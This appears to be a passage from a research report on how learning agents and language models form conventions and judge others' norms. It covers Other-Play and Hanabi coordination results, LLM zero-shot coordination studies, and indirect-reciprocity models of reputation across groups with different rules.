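If both pull the tenth lever, they always match and get 0.9, about eight times as much. It is the only lever that strangers can single out without prior agreement, so they should prefer it even if it paid only 0.2. In general, with n equally good levers, strangers do better with a unique lever whenever it pays more than 1/n.

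Inside a settled group, however, pulling the tenth lever looks like a mistake, because a member who does so gets nothing. A player who pulls it with a stranger trained by ordinary self-play also gets nothing. Pulling it is a good choice only if the other player has reasoned, or trained, in the same way.

### Relabelling the partner's choices

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, still trains an agent with a copy of itself. But in each training episode, it randomly relabels the nine equal levers separately for each player, so one player's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7. An agent that always pulls lever 3 is now paired with a partner that pulls each of the nine equally often, so its reward averages 0.11 even in training. The tenth lever has no equal to swap with, so it still gives a reward of 0.9 every time. Ordinary reward learning then leads the agent to choose the tenth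 lever.

In symbols, the method looks for the policy

π* = argmax E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ

J is the expected reward, and π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy. Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, which are the relabellings of situations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. For example, swapping left and right is a symmetry on a road where nothing else distinguishes the two sides.

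Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, a second designer can do no better than to use it too, and that no other stable pair of learning rules earns more. The proof assumes that labels carry no shared meaning. People might all pull the first lever in the row because it comes first, but Other-Play ignores such clues.

An agent that knows left and right are interchangeable can work out, without observing other groups, that the side of the road its group drives on is arbitrary and that another group could have settled on the other side. It couldn't learn this from scoldings and fines. The agent still can't tell whether any group does use the other side. Symmetry also helps little with the pink berry taboo, because eating a tasty berry and leaving it on the bush are not interchangeable. At most, the agent could infer that if pink and blue berries were equally good, its group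 could as easily have banned the blue ones.

### Results in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. They try to play the cards in each of five colours in order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Because hints are scarce, regular partners give them extra meanings.

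Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point. The table shows average scores.

| Training method | With training partner | With other agents trained the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

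The first row shows the failure most clearly. One self-play agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the agent it was paired with took that hint to mean "play the second card". Other-Play removes conventions that depend on a particular colour, since the colours are interchangeable, but it doesn't remove all the others. One agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works the same way however the colours are swapped. Card prediction, an extra exercise in which agents learn to judge whether a card is playable, helped slightly more than Other-Play did, presumably because agents that attend to the actual cards have less need for secret codes.

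The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Different people played each deck with the two agents, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

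The self-play agent in that test had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but it scored less than half of that with people. Agents that share a design and a training method can agree because of what they share, so their agreement is weak evidence of what an outsider will do.

### When nobody supplies the symmetries

Other-Play works only if the designer already knows the symmetries. They are obvious in Hanabi, but *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding them is computationally hard in general. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn symmetries from interaction by searching for relabellings that leave the expected reward unchanged. The learned symmetries worked better than the standard ones, but the results depend heavily on which policies the search starts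 from.

Two other approaches don't use symmetries. Cui and colleagues start with a player that acts at random, then train a second player to respond to the first, a third to respond to the second, and so on, with all the players learning at the same time. This method gave competitive results in Hanabi. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give agents a bonus for staying unpredictable during training. They prove that, in an idealised form of learning, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy.

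Their example shows why this can help. Two players each choose action 1, 2 or 3. They each get 2 if both choose 1 or both choose 2, −2 if one chooses 1 and the other 2, and 1 if either chooses 3. Agents trained by self-play settle on 1 or 2, so agents trained separately average 0 when paired. But against a partner that acts at random, actions 1 and 2 average 1/3 and action 3 always gets 1. An agent that can't yet rely on its partner therefore learns to choose the safe action, 3.

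The same reasoning fails in the lever game. With a partner that pulls levers at random, the tenth lever gives an average reward of 0.09, and each of the others gives 0.1. Both approaches start with a nearly random partner, so both steer agents away from the one lever that strangers could agree on. Forkel and colleagues set a new record for cross-play in Hanabi, but they also found games in which a bonus large enough to make all runs agree leaves the agents playing very badly.

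### Watching the group first

Other-Play suits an agent that knows nothing about the group it will join. A driver who is moving to London can watch the traffic first. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, observationally augmented self-play, gives the agent a small set D of observations, each recording a situation s and what a member of the group did in it, a. The agent then trains in simulation to maximise

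expected reward in self-play + λ Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over the observations in D. The second term rises as the agent's policy π makes the observed acts more probable, and λ sets how much this counts.

In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each driver, were enough to guide the agent to the correct side of the road. An agent that copied the same 20 observations without self-play failed, because they are far too few to teach it to drive. Through self-play, the agent learns which conventions are possible and how to follow them. The observations then only have to show which convention the group uses, and seeing a single car on the left is nearly enough to do that.

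Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a small language. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go there. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so agents that trained separately were unlikely to choose the same one and did poorly when paired. A speaker can learn the group's language by copying alone, since it needs only three symbols. A listener also has to learn how to get to the landmarks, and needed self-play as well as observations.

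In a third game, one convention was better than the other. Two agents could gather plants for 1 point each, or hunt a stag together for 5 points each. Self-play never led to joint hunting, because hunting earns no points until the partner has learned it too. Agents that had observed hunters often learned to hunt, and they scored higher than pairs that had trained together from the start without observations. Contact with another group can therefore give an agent a better convention than its own group would have found.

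The method assumes that the observed group already follows a stable convention and that the agent will join that group. Observations made in Chicago would mislead a driver in London. The agent also has to retrain for each new group, and each time it learns a policy for one place, with no record of how places differ.

### Storing the task apart from the partner

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, use separate parts of a network to represent what a task requires and what a partner happens to do. In their simplest game, two players each choose one of four options and score if they both choose the same good option. In situation A, only option 1 is good. In situation B, options 2 and 4 are equally good, so partners need a convention for choosing between them.

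The network has one task module, g, which it uses with everyone, and a partner module, h_i, for each partner i. It multiplies their outputs to get the probability of action a in situation s:

π_i(a | s) = g(a | s) × h_i(a | z) / Z_i

Here z is the task module's summary of the situation, and Z_i makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nothing so far forces the two modules to divide the work sensibly, so training adds a penalty:

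D(s) = Σ_a | g(a | s) − (1/n) Σ_i π_i(a | s) |

This pulls the task module towards the average of what the agent does with its n partners. Suppose all the partners use option 1 in situation A, but in situation B half use option 2 and half use option 4. The task module then learns to give option 1 a probability of 1 in A, and options 2 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each in B. When a new partner arrives, the agent keeps the task module and starts a fresh partner module. On the first try, it matches its partner every time in A and half the time in B. An agent that chose among the four options at random would match a quarter of the time in both.

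Shih and colleagues first checked that people carry habits over as the design assumes. Twenty-three pairs, with partners in separate rooms, played three situations five times each, then three new ones. Two of the new situations had two good options. Pairs coordinated much better on their first try when those two options were the same as in a situation they had already played together. In the experiments with artificial agents, the network with the penalty generally adapted to new partners better than the alternatives, which included one network for all partners, separate modules without the penalty, and a general method for fast adaptation. The tasks were the game above, a block-building puzzle in which only one player sees the goal, and a small version of Hanabi.

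This design builds the distinction between local and universal rules into the architecture. The task module stores what is "universal" in the sense that all partners do it, and the partner modules store what varies between partners. As with towns, partners who choose independently would probably differ if several options were equally good, so their agreement is evidence that only one option is good.

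The network also fails in the same way. If all the training partners come from a town where everybody uses option 2, the average in situation B puts all the probability on option 2, and the task module stores a local habit as if the task required it. This is hard to undo because the network multiplies the outputs of the task module and the partner module. If the task module gives option 4 a probability near zero, the agent won't try it unless the partner module favours it very strongly. The network also has no layer for groups, so a second visitor from the town that uses option 4 gets a fresh partner module, and the agent has to relearn what it could have learned from the first.

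### Zero-shot coordination in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods give agents other kinds of common ground with strangers. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with a single partner on a huge variety of generated tasks, and these agents cooperated with people better than agents trained by competing methods. A likely reason is that a habit tailored to one task is useless in the next, so the agents keep only general habits. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects, which also improved their play with unknown partners.

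*ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a set of policies that work well with one another. These sets can overlap because an adaptable agent can follow whichever convention its partner uses, much as someone who speaks both English and French can use either language. Identifying a particular convention is harder. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) points out that a lower score with a new partner shows that a convention existed, but not what it was or whether people share it.

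Language models can also use the meanings of words, which Other-Play rules out, but this helps only if they interpret the words the same way. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested mostly older models on simple games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or leaving it off, which loses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall between them. Strangers who rely on the light will agree about its meaning half the time and so average 0. Removing the wall guarantees 5, so, like the tenth lever, it is the better choice for strangers.

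Most of the models relied on the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, but decided that a lit bulb would usually mean "cat". GPT-5.2 called it natural for a lit bulb to mean "dog". Some programs that models wrote matched the words in alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but "Hund" before "Katze" in German. These models mistook an arbitrary choice for the only possible one, as Burge's isolated society did.

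Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a short text telling them to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. With this text, the two models they tested most closely, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, removed the wall every time. But the same text lowered their scores in a ten-round version, where partners have time to establish a signal. When each model played with copies of itself, Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 96 points to 50 and GPT-5.2 from 83 to 50, because they took the safe option in every round and never developed a convention.

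Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues revisited the question with late-2026 models in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026). Each model had up to two hours to write a program that plays a game, test it against itself and revise it. The main test was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The table gives scores averaged over six kitchen layouts.

| Method | Policy paired with itself | Policies from separate runs |
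|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Programs written by different models also worked well together. Two of the layouts require partners to settle on a convention during play, so the programs can adapt to each other as well as avoid arbitrary choices. In one version of the card game Yokai, programs written by these two models scored 6.9 and 6.5 points, while pairs of people scored 5.7. Weaker models did worse, and repeated testing and revision seem to have been essential.

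Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on similar text may coordinate partly because they share background knowledge. The models probably did not memorise solutions, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts and the programs also did well in two new kitchens. But shared assumptions about how a sensible cook behaves could still help them. Because two such models are not independent groups, their success is weaker evidence of how they would coordinate with a group whose habits were unfamiliar to them.

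Hanabi comes closer to testing that. In the study, the Will-Hanabi bot follows conventions written down by a community of human players. The best earlier method scored 5.6 when paired with it. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 without instructions and 20.3 after the model had read the conventions, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with itself. The best results came from a neural network that trained by self-play while being pushed towards the moves of a model's program. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method is similar but uses observations instead of a program. However, the researchers supplied the convention in these tests, and the model did not have to find out which group its partner belonged to.

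### Who pays for predictability

A convention may serve some members of a group badly even when the group settles on it. In *Unequal Norms Emerge Under Coordination Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Gelpí and Cunningham (2023) simulated agents that gather wood or stone and sell it to a market. The market is also a learning agent, and a sale goes through only if it correctly guesses whether the seller is offering wood or stone. It sees one code for the seller's group and another for the individual seller. In the Wood group, most members are good at chopping wood and a minority at mining stone. In the Stone group, the proportions are reversed.

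Agents succeed in about 95% of attempts at the task they are good at and 15% at the other, and each sale takes two units. The table uses these figures to give a rough estimate of the average number of steps a member of the minority Wood group needs per sale, counting failed attempts to sell.

| How the market guesses | Majority, selling wood | Minority, selling stone | Minority, selling wood |
|---|---|---|---|
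| At random | 4.1 | 4.1 | 15.3 |
| By group | 3.1 | Never sells | 14.3 |
| By individual | 3.1 | 3.1 | 14.3 |

If the market assumes that everyone in the Wood group sells wood, the majority needs a quarter fewer steps per sale than if the market guessed at random. The miners in the group have to switch to chopping, which they do badly, and need three and a half times as many steps as with random guessing. On these figures, the group's average sales per step rise only if the majority makes up more than about 70% of the group.

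Tang and colleagues ran 900 simulations, with majorities from 50% to 90% and populations of 64, 128 or 256. When the market guessed at random, minority agents kept almost entirely to the work they were good at. When the market learned to predict, they spent slightly more time on average on the majority's work than on their own, though this varied widely between runs. Compared with random guessing, the majority earned more, the minority earned less, and average earnings rose. Nobody punished the miners, but they learned from reward, so failing to sell their stone was enough to change what they did.

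Minority agents conformed more when they were a smaller share of their group and when the whole population was larger. Tang and colleagues attribute the effect of population size to the difficulty of telling so many individuals apart, which makes it easier to rely on the group code.

The simulations show the burden on the minority more clearly than the group's need for the convention. Tang and colleagues compared a market that predicts with one that guesses at random, so the higher average may come from prediction of any kind. The last row of the table suggests that a market with information about each seller would serve the majority just as well and the miners far better. Adding a condition where the market receives only the individual codes would separate the benefit of being predictable from the harm of being judged by one's group.

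## What goes wrong when agents judge others by their own norms

Groups with different conventions lose the benefits of working together, but neither group has to blame the other. When the rules are norms, members of each group may punish outsiders for doing what the outsiders' own group expects. Most of the theory about this models a very mild sanction, a refusal to help.

### Helping people in good standing

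In a small village, people can help those who have helped them. In a city, where they mostly meet strangers, they can still help those who have helped others, which researchers call *indirect reciprocity*. The standard model is the donation game, in which a donor can give up something to provide a larger benefit to a recipient, such as giving up 1 point so that the recipient gains 5. Someone who never helps keeps that point each time, so helping survives only if people refuse to help those who don't help. The model therefore gives everyone a good or bad standing, and onlookers update the donor's standing after each encounter. *Discriminators* help people they consider good and refuse the rest.

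Onlookers also need a rule for judging what others do. The four most common rules all approve of helping someone good and disapprove of refusing to help them, but they differ on how to judge helping or refusing someone bad.

| Rule of judgement | A donor who helps someone bad is | A donor who refuses someone bad is |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad |
| Shunning | bad | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | good |
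| Stern Judging | bad | good |

Under Scoring, a donor who refuses to help a cheat loses her own good standing. Stern Judging avoids this, and it lets a cheat recover quickly because one correct act restores good standing. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found in *Stern-Judging* that this rule emerged when simulated groups competed.

Within a group, cooperation seems to depend on members judging others by the rule they follow themselves. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, paired 16 rules for acting with 65,536 rules for judging and evaluated all 1,048,576 combinations. A cluster of 1,024 combinations was both highly cooperative and highly stable. In all of these, people in good standing help the good and refuse the bad. When the other player also follows the community's rule for acting, onlookers judge people good if they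 act as that rule prescribes and bad if they don't. Members can therefore help people who follow the same rule and withhold help from everyone else.

"Everyone else" could include people from another town whose rule works equally well there. The study does not cover that case because it assumes the whole population shares one public view of each person's standing.

### How a justified refusal becomes an offence

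Suppose everyone in town A follows Stern Judging, but people see different events. Rex refuses to help a neighbour in good standing, and only Dora sees it.

| What happens | Who sees it | What the onlooker concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Rex refuses a good neighbour | Dora | Rex is bad |
| Dora refuses Rex | Olga, who thinks Rex is good | Dora is bad |
| Olga refuses Dora | Sam, who thinks Dora is good | Olga is bad |
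| Sam refuses Olga | Tess, who thinks Olga is good | Sam is bad |

Only Rex did anything wrong. Dora, Olga and Sam all applied the rule correctly to what they knew, and each lost someone's good opinion for it. The error also spreads when agents help each other. If Tess now helps Dora, Olga will think worse of Tess for helping someone she considers bad.

*Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) gives equations that let us calculate how fast this happens. Suppose everyone is a discriminator and starts in good standing, 2% of attempts to help fail, and onlookers get 2% of their judgements wrong. The table shows the share of people an average onlooker considers good after each round.

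| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onlookers share one view of everybody | 100% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Each onlooker has a separate view | 100% | 96% | 89% | 78% | 64% | 54% | 50% |

When people form separate views of each other, a person's standing after six rounds is as likely to be bad as good. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, explain why this destroys cooperation. Half the population thinks well of any given person, however that person behaves. Someone who never helps therefore receives as much help as a discriminator without giving any, and others copy them until nobody helps. According to *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024), this is why Stern Judging often looks like the best rule in models with public reputations but does very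 badly in most models with private ones.

### Judging from the actor's point of view

Olga's own opinion of Rex led her to condemn Dora. Radzvilavicius and colleagues let an observer use the donor's opinion of the recipient with probability E, and the observer's own opinion otherwise. They call this empathy, but the observer only needs to know whether the donor considers the recipient good. If Olga had known that Dora considered Rex bad, she would have approved of the refusal.

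In their simulations, 100 agents either always helped, never helped or discriminated, and tended to copy those who earned more. The effect of perspective-taking (E) depended on which of four rules the agents used to judge each other. Cooperation under Stern Judging was low when E was near 0, but higher than under any other rule when E was high. Cooperation also rose with E under Simple Standing. E made no difference under Scoring, which ignores the recipient's standing, and Scoring produced the most cooperation when E was 0. Shunning always produced the least. The best rule therefore depends on whether observers can take another's point of view.

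Perspective-taking can also spread by itself when agents copy the E of those who earn more. Under Stern Judging, the outcome depends on the population's starting E. If the recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up and both error rates are 2%, the researchers' formula gives a tipping point of about 0.27. A population of discriminators that starts below this point falls to E = 0 and is then taken over by defectors, while one that starts above it rises to about 0.73 and stays there. Under Shunning, E goes to 0 or 1. Under Simple Standing, E falls to 0 in the long run and cooperation eventually collapses, because a high E allows agents who help everyone to enter the population, and once they are present, agents with a lower E earn more.

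The equations suggest why Stern Judging has a tipping point. An agent that takes donors' perspectives thinks well of more people and so helps more of them. This improves its reputation only if onlookers usually agree that those people deserve help. When opinions are scattered, onlookers often hold the help against it. If everyone instead judged purely from the actor's point of view, an agent could refuse anyone it considered bad and keep its good reputation, so it would gain nothing by being more tolerant. Judging this way also rewards dishonesty. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, point out that a donor could avoid helping by pretending to think badly of everyone.

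The main limit of the 2019 model is that its agents can disagree about reputations but not about norms. Suppose Olga follows Stern Judging, while Ben comes from town B, where people follow Simple Standing. Both consider Rex bad. Ben helps Rex anyway, which Simple Standing allows. Olga judges Ben using his opinion of Rex, but it matches her own, so she condemns him for helping someone bad. To see that he did nothing wrong by his town's norm, she would have to represent that norm as well as his opinion of Rex. The model also assumes that observers know the donor's opinion, whereas a real observer would have to infer it or ask.

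### Groups with different rules of judgement

Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, do let the rules differ. They divide a population into "gossip groups", whose members share one view of everybody, including outsiders. Each group observes and makes mistakes separately. The table shows results for two equal groups of discriminators, again with 2% errors.

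| Judging group's rule | Other group's rule | Own members it considers good | Outsiders it considers good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Stern Judging | 97% | 47% |
| Stern Judging | Simple Standing | 96% | 75% |
| Simple Standing | Stern Judging | 96% | 83% |
| Simple Standing | Simple Standing | 96% | 90% |

In the first row, two groups with the same rule think badly of about half of each other's members, only because they gossip separately. Sharing a rule therefore doesn't prevent groups from condemning each other, and two groups with different rules can get on better than two with the same rule if one of the rules is lenient.

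The researchers then let people move to the group whose members earn more. Stern Judging usually won, even when it started in the minority. The middle rows show why it beats Simple Standing. Members of the Stern Judging group get help from 83% of outsiders and give it to 75%. Receiving help adds 5 points and giving it takes away 1, so they gain about 3.4 points per exchange of help with an outsider, while Simple Standing members gain 2.9. Both groups do equally well among their own members. Stern Judging, the harsher rule, spreads because its followers help outsiders less often than outsiders help them, so its success is no evidence that it judges outsiders fairly. The result also depends on gossip, since Simple Standing beat the other rules when everyone judged privately.

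If people can't change groups, having more groups can reduce cooperation. When all groups used Stern Judging and help gave the recipient twice what the helper gave up, cooperation fell from 93% with one group to 71% with two. It fell further with three or more, and eventually defectors could take over. Under Simple Standing, the number of groups had little effect.

Cooperation recovers if agents mostly interact with their own group. With strong enough separation, it survived under Stern Judging with as many as five groups. Agents do better by avoiding those who may misjudge them, even though they have no built-in dislike of outsiders. Kessinger and colleagues found that agents who kept to their own group more than others did could always spread, unless interacting with outsiders was more rewarding. Avoidance therefore protects cooperation inside each group but removes the contact through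 which members could learn other groups' rules.

Relying on group labels can make these problems worse. In *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, agents can judge one another by group stereotypes. Stereotyping can spread and persist even when it reduces cooperation overall, and agents favour their own group especially strongly under Stern Judging. People can also get a bad reputation because they belong to both a small group and a larger one. Someone who gives everything to her own town, for example, looks generous to the town but selfish to the wider region. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* places small local groups inside a larger one and shows that concern for local reputation can undermine cooperation in the larger group.

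The rules in these models agree on how to treat people in good standing, so they differ less than the norms of A and B. Suppose people in A treat anyone who eats pink berries as bad, and follow Stern Judging. They then judge nearly everyone in B to be bad, and a resident of A who helps a traveller from B loses his own good standing. People in B see A's residents turning away harmless travellers and judge those residents to be bad. This extrapolation suggests that a taboo on a worthless berry could end all help between the towns. More accurate observation wouldn't prevent this, because both sides already have the facts right.

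### Can public reputations replace perspective-taking?

Within one group, an institution can largely prevent disagreement among onlookers by assessing everybody and announcing the results. Kessinger and Plotkin consider a single assessor who uses Stern Judging and is wrong 2% of the time. If attempts to help never fail, the assessor calls a discriminator good 98% of the time and a person who never helps good only 4% of the time.

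In the 2021 study by Radzvilavicius and colleagues, strict institutions with more than one assessor produced as much cooperation under Stern Judging as perspective-taking did. Once everyone relies on such an institution, people who trust their own judgement do worse, because they sometimes refuse to cooperate with someone who has a good public reputation, and everyone else then punishes them. The two solutions can also interfere with each other, since people who already take one another's perspective often have less to gain from following an institution.

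An institution's members need an income, so people must pay a tax, and some will try to avoid it. Kessinger and Plotkin calculate that discriminators who evade the tax cannot spread if the chance of being audited in each round is greater than the tax as a share of the gains from cooperation. A tax of a fifth of those gains therefore requires auditing each person more than once every five rounds on average. The members who assess reputations need auditing too, because they could take bribes in return for good ones.

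Institutions help less between groups. A gossip group in the model of Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin can also represent a town with its own institution, so two towns with separate institutions can condemn each other in the same way. A single institution for both towns would end the disagreement, but it would overrule B if it applied A's rules to everyone. To be fair to both, it would have to judge each person by the rules that apply to that person, so it would need to work out how far each rule reaches, as any other observer must.

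Some remedies need neither an institution nor perspective-taking. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (2024), Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues have each observer look at two of a person's acts and call the person bad only if both look bad. If errors make about one good act in 25 look bad, two good acts will both look bad only about once in 600 times. Where discriminators who judged this way were already common, more than 99.8% of interactions were cooperative, even under Stern Judging with private opinions. Plotkin told the John Templeton Foundation that the researchers have not tested the rule in the field. *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation* (2023), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes another remedy, which replaces the labels "good" and "bad" with numerical scores.

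Michel-Mata and colleagues report that their result also holds when norms vary within a population. However, a second look mainly corrects for accidents, and an observer from A who looks twice at a resident of B may well see the resident eat a berry both times.

Kobe University (2026) describes a 2026 study by Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues in which observers judge the recipient as well as the donor. In the version that worked best, they think well of anyone who gets help and badly of anyone who doesn't. Opinions then tend to align, because people judge someone by how others treat them. Of more than a million combinations of rules, 61 were both stable and highly cooperative, and all 61 updated the recipient's standing in some way. Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion and bullying. A visitor from B would be an easy target, because one refusal would give everyone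 who saw it a reason to refuse as well.

### Enforcing too widely and excusing too much

A traveller from A who scolds people in B for eating berries enforces a local custom on outsiders. A traveller who sees a man poison a well in B and says nothing because customs differ makes the opposite error and excuses a serious harm as a local custom. Never judging outsiders prevents the first error but guarantees the second, and enforcing home rules everywhere does the reverse. Even three-year-olds do better than either policy, because they hold outsiders to the ban on harm more than to the rules of a game.

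The better choice depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. Let p be the probability that a rule is universal in the practice-independent sense, so that it binds the stranger whatever people in his town do. If it is, enforcing it gains b. If the rule is only local, enforcing it costs c. Doing nothing counts as 0, so enforcement pays on average when

p × b − (1 − p) × c > 0, which means p > c / (b + c)

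The table applies this to the berry and the well, with invented figures.

| Act | Gain if the rule is universal (b) | Cost if it is local (c) | Enforce if p is above | Average result of enforcing at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a pink berry | 1 | 3 | 75% | −2.6 |
| Poisoning a well | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | +91 |

An observer who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the rule binds the stranger should leave the berry-eater alone and stop the poisoner. The figures for the well need not be precise, since the threshold would still be about 9% if stopping the poisoner were worth only 100. In practice, the rule about the well is also far more likely to bind the stranger, because anyone can see that poison would harm people who never agreed to it.

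A child who has lived only in A can't raise p by counting scoldings, but she can lower c by choosing a milder response. If asking "Are those safe to eat?" did as much good as a scolding but caused a harm of only 0.1 when out of place, the threshold for the berry would fall from 75% to about 9%. She might also learn something about B's rule from the answer.

The calculation assumes that the agent counts the harm it does to the stranger, but an agent that learns only from its own rewards ignores that harm. If people in A applaud whoever fines a berry-eater, such an agent gets rewarded for the fine whether or not the rule applies to the eater, so it learns to punish at any value of p.

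Local approval can also produce the opposite error. Fessler and colleagues point out that people who defy local authorities often suffer for it, so someone whose leaders approve of a beating has a reason to call it custom and keep quiet.

### Learning how to punish from others

An observer who correctly judges that a rule applies still has to decide how to respond when someone breaks it. Groups have rules about this too, which psychologists call *metanorms*. A survey of 57 countries by Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues found that people in Canada and the United States generally thought it more appropriate to do nothing than to punish. In 26 of the countries, people favoured a verbal rebuke. A newcomer who knows a group's rule can therefore still earn disapproval by enforcing it in a way the group considers inappropriate.

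*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, an experiment published in 2026, tested whether people pick up metanorms by watching others. First, 314 adults in Quebec read 17 short descriptions of violations, such as swearing at a children's daycare. For each, they rated how inappropriate the violation was and chose whether to do nothing, gossip about the offender, avoid the offender or make a cutting remark. They then read 22 new descriptions, guessed what an earlier participant had chosen for each, and saw the real answer. The researchers had selected these answers so that 15 of the 22 showed the same kind of punishment. Finally, participants judged the original 17 again.

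At the start, participants chose to do nothing in 73% of cases. The table gives the estimated probability of choosing each punishment for a violation of average seriousness, among participants who had mostly seen others choose it.

| Punishment observed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 2.6% | 6.0% |
| Avoidance | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Cutting remark | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The changes are small, but participants had never seen anyone respond to these violations, so they must have learned something general about how people punish. The reward learners in an earlier section did the same when they practised enforcing one taboo and then enforced another. The evidence is strongest for gossip, which rose more among those who had watched gossip than in either of the other groups. Avoidance and cutting remarks each rose significantly more among those who had watched them than in one of the other groups,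 but not both. Punishment also increased overall, but some of that increase could come from answering the same questions twice, since every group watched mostly punitive people and none watched tolerant ones. The participants were mostly white, well-educated women, and they reported what they would do rather than punishing anyone.

Overall, participants did not rate the violations as more inappropriate afterwards. Ratings rose by only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale for violations where a participant had switched from doing nothing to punishing. So people can become more punitive without coming to think the acts much worse. An observer who sees a newcomer in A start to gossip about berry-eaters should not assume that she now believes in the taboo.

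The experiment did not test whether people would limit their new habits to the group they had learned them from, because participants knew the people they observed only by ID number. Researchers could test this by telling participants that those people all came from one of two towns, then asking how they would respond to violations in the other. If participants punished more there too, they would be applying one group's metanorm to another that might not share it.

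## How language-model agents form conventions and learn unfamiliar norms

The reward learners in earlier sections started with no knowledge of any society, so everything they learned about rules came from the group they trained in. Language models, by contrast, learn to predict text before they join a group, and that text includes accounts of food taboos, table manners, border towns and travellers who gave offence without meaning to.

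A language model is trained on text about thousands of communities, which helps it judge how far a rule reaches. It can predict from the start that greetings vary from place to place and that bans on murder vary much less. A child who has seen only town A cannot tell how much towns differ, because that takes evidence from at least two. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) uses a cleaning robot to show what language models changed. In 2016, safety researchers thought it would be hard to make a robot throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, because they assumed that a designer would have to build the difference into its rewards. A language model has already learned from its training text that somebody probably wants the phone back.

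Training text can also mislead a model, which may mistake a custom familiar from that text for the local one. Copies of the same model start with the same expectations in every group they join.

### A theory of people as language models

Leibo and colleagues also use language models to explain how people follow norms. In their theory, a person is like an actor playing a part. The actor takes in the situation, recalls relevant memories and asks three questions: "What kind of situation is this?", "What kind of person am I?" and "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The answer to the last question is a likely continuation of what came before, much as a language model continues a prompt. Leibo and colleagues call this predictive pattern completion.

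For example, Alice sees an apple and a banana, and remembers that she is hungry and likes apples. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she will probably eat the banana. These predictions don't require numbers for how much Alice values an apple or fears a fine. The revised version of the theory, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, presents this as its main advantage over theories in which people maximise reward, where small changes to such numbers can change the predictions a great deal.

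The theory defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. To test whether an actor is sensitive to convention, one could replace some of its memories of people doing one thing with memories of them doing another. If it is, it should become more likely to switch as more memories are replaced. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it. The berry taboo therefore consists in how the people of A respond to anyone who eats the berries. The pattern of sanctioning must also have "generic" scope, meaning that it extends over a large group of mostly strangers, so a family's private rule doesn't count as a norm.

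"Scope" here means the size of the group that shares the convention. In this report it means the people and places to which a norm applies, which can be different. If everyone in A is disgusted by berry-eaters in B, the sanctioning pattern is confined to A, but the rule they enforce also covers B.

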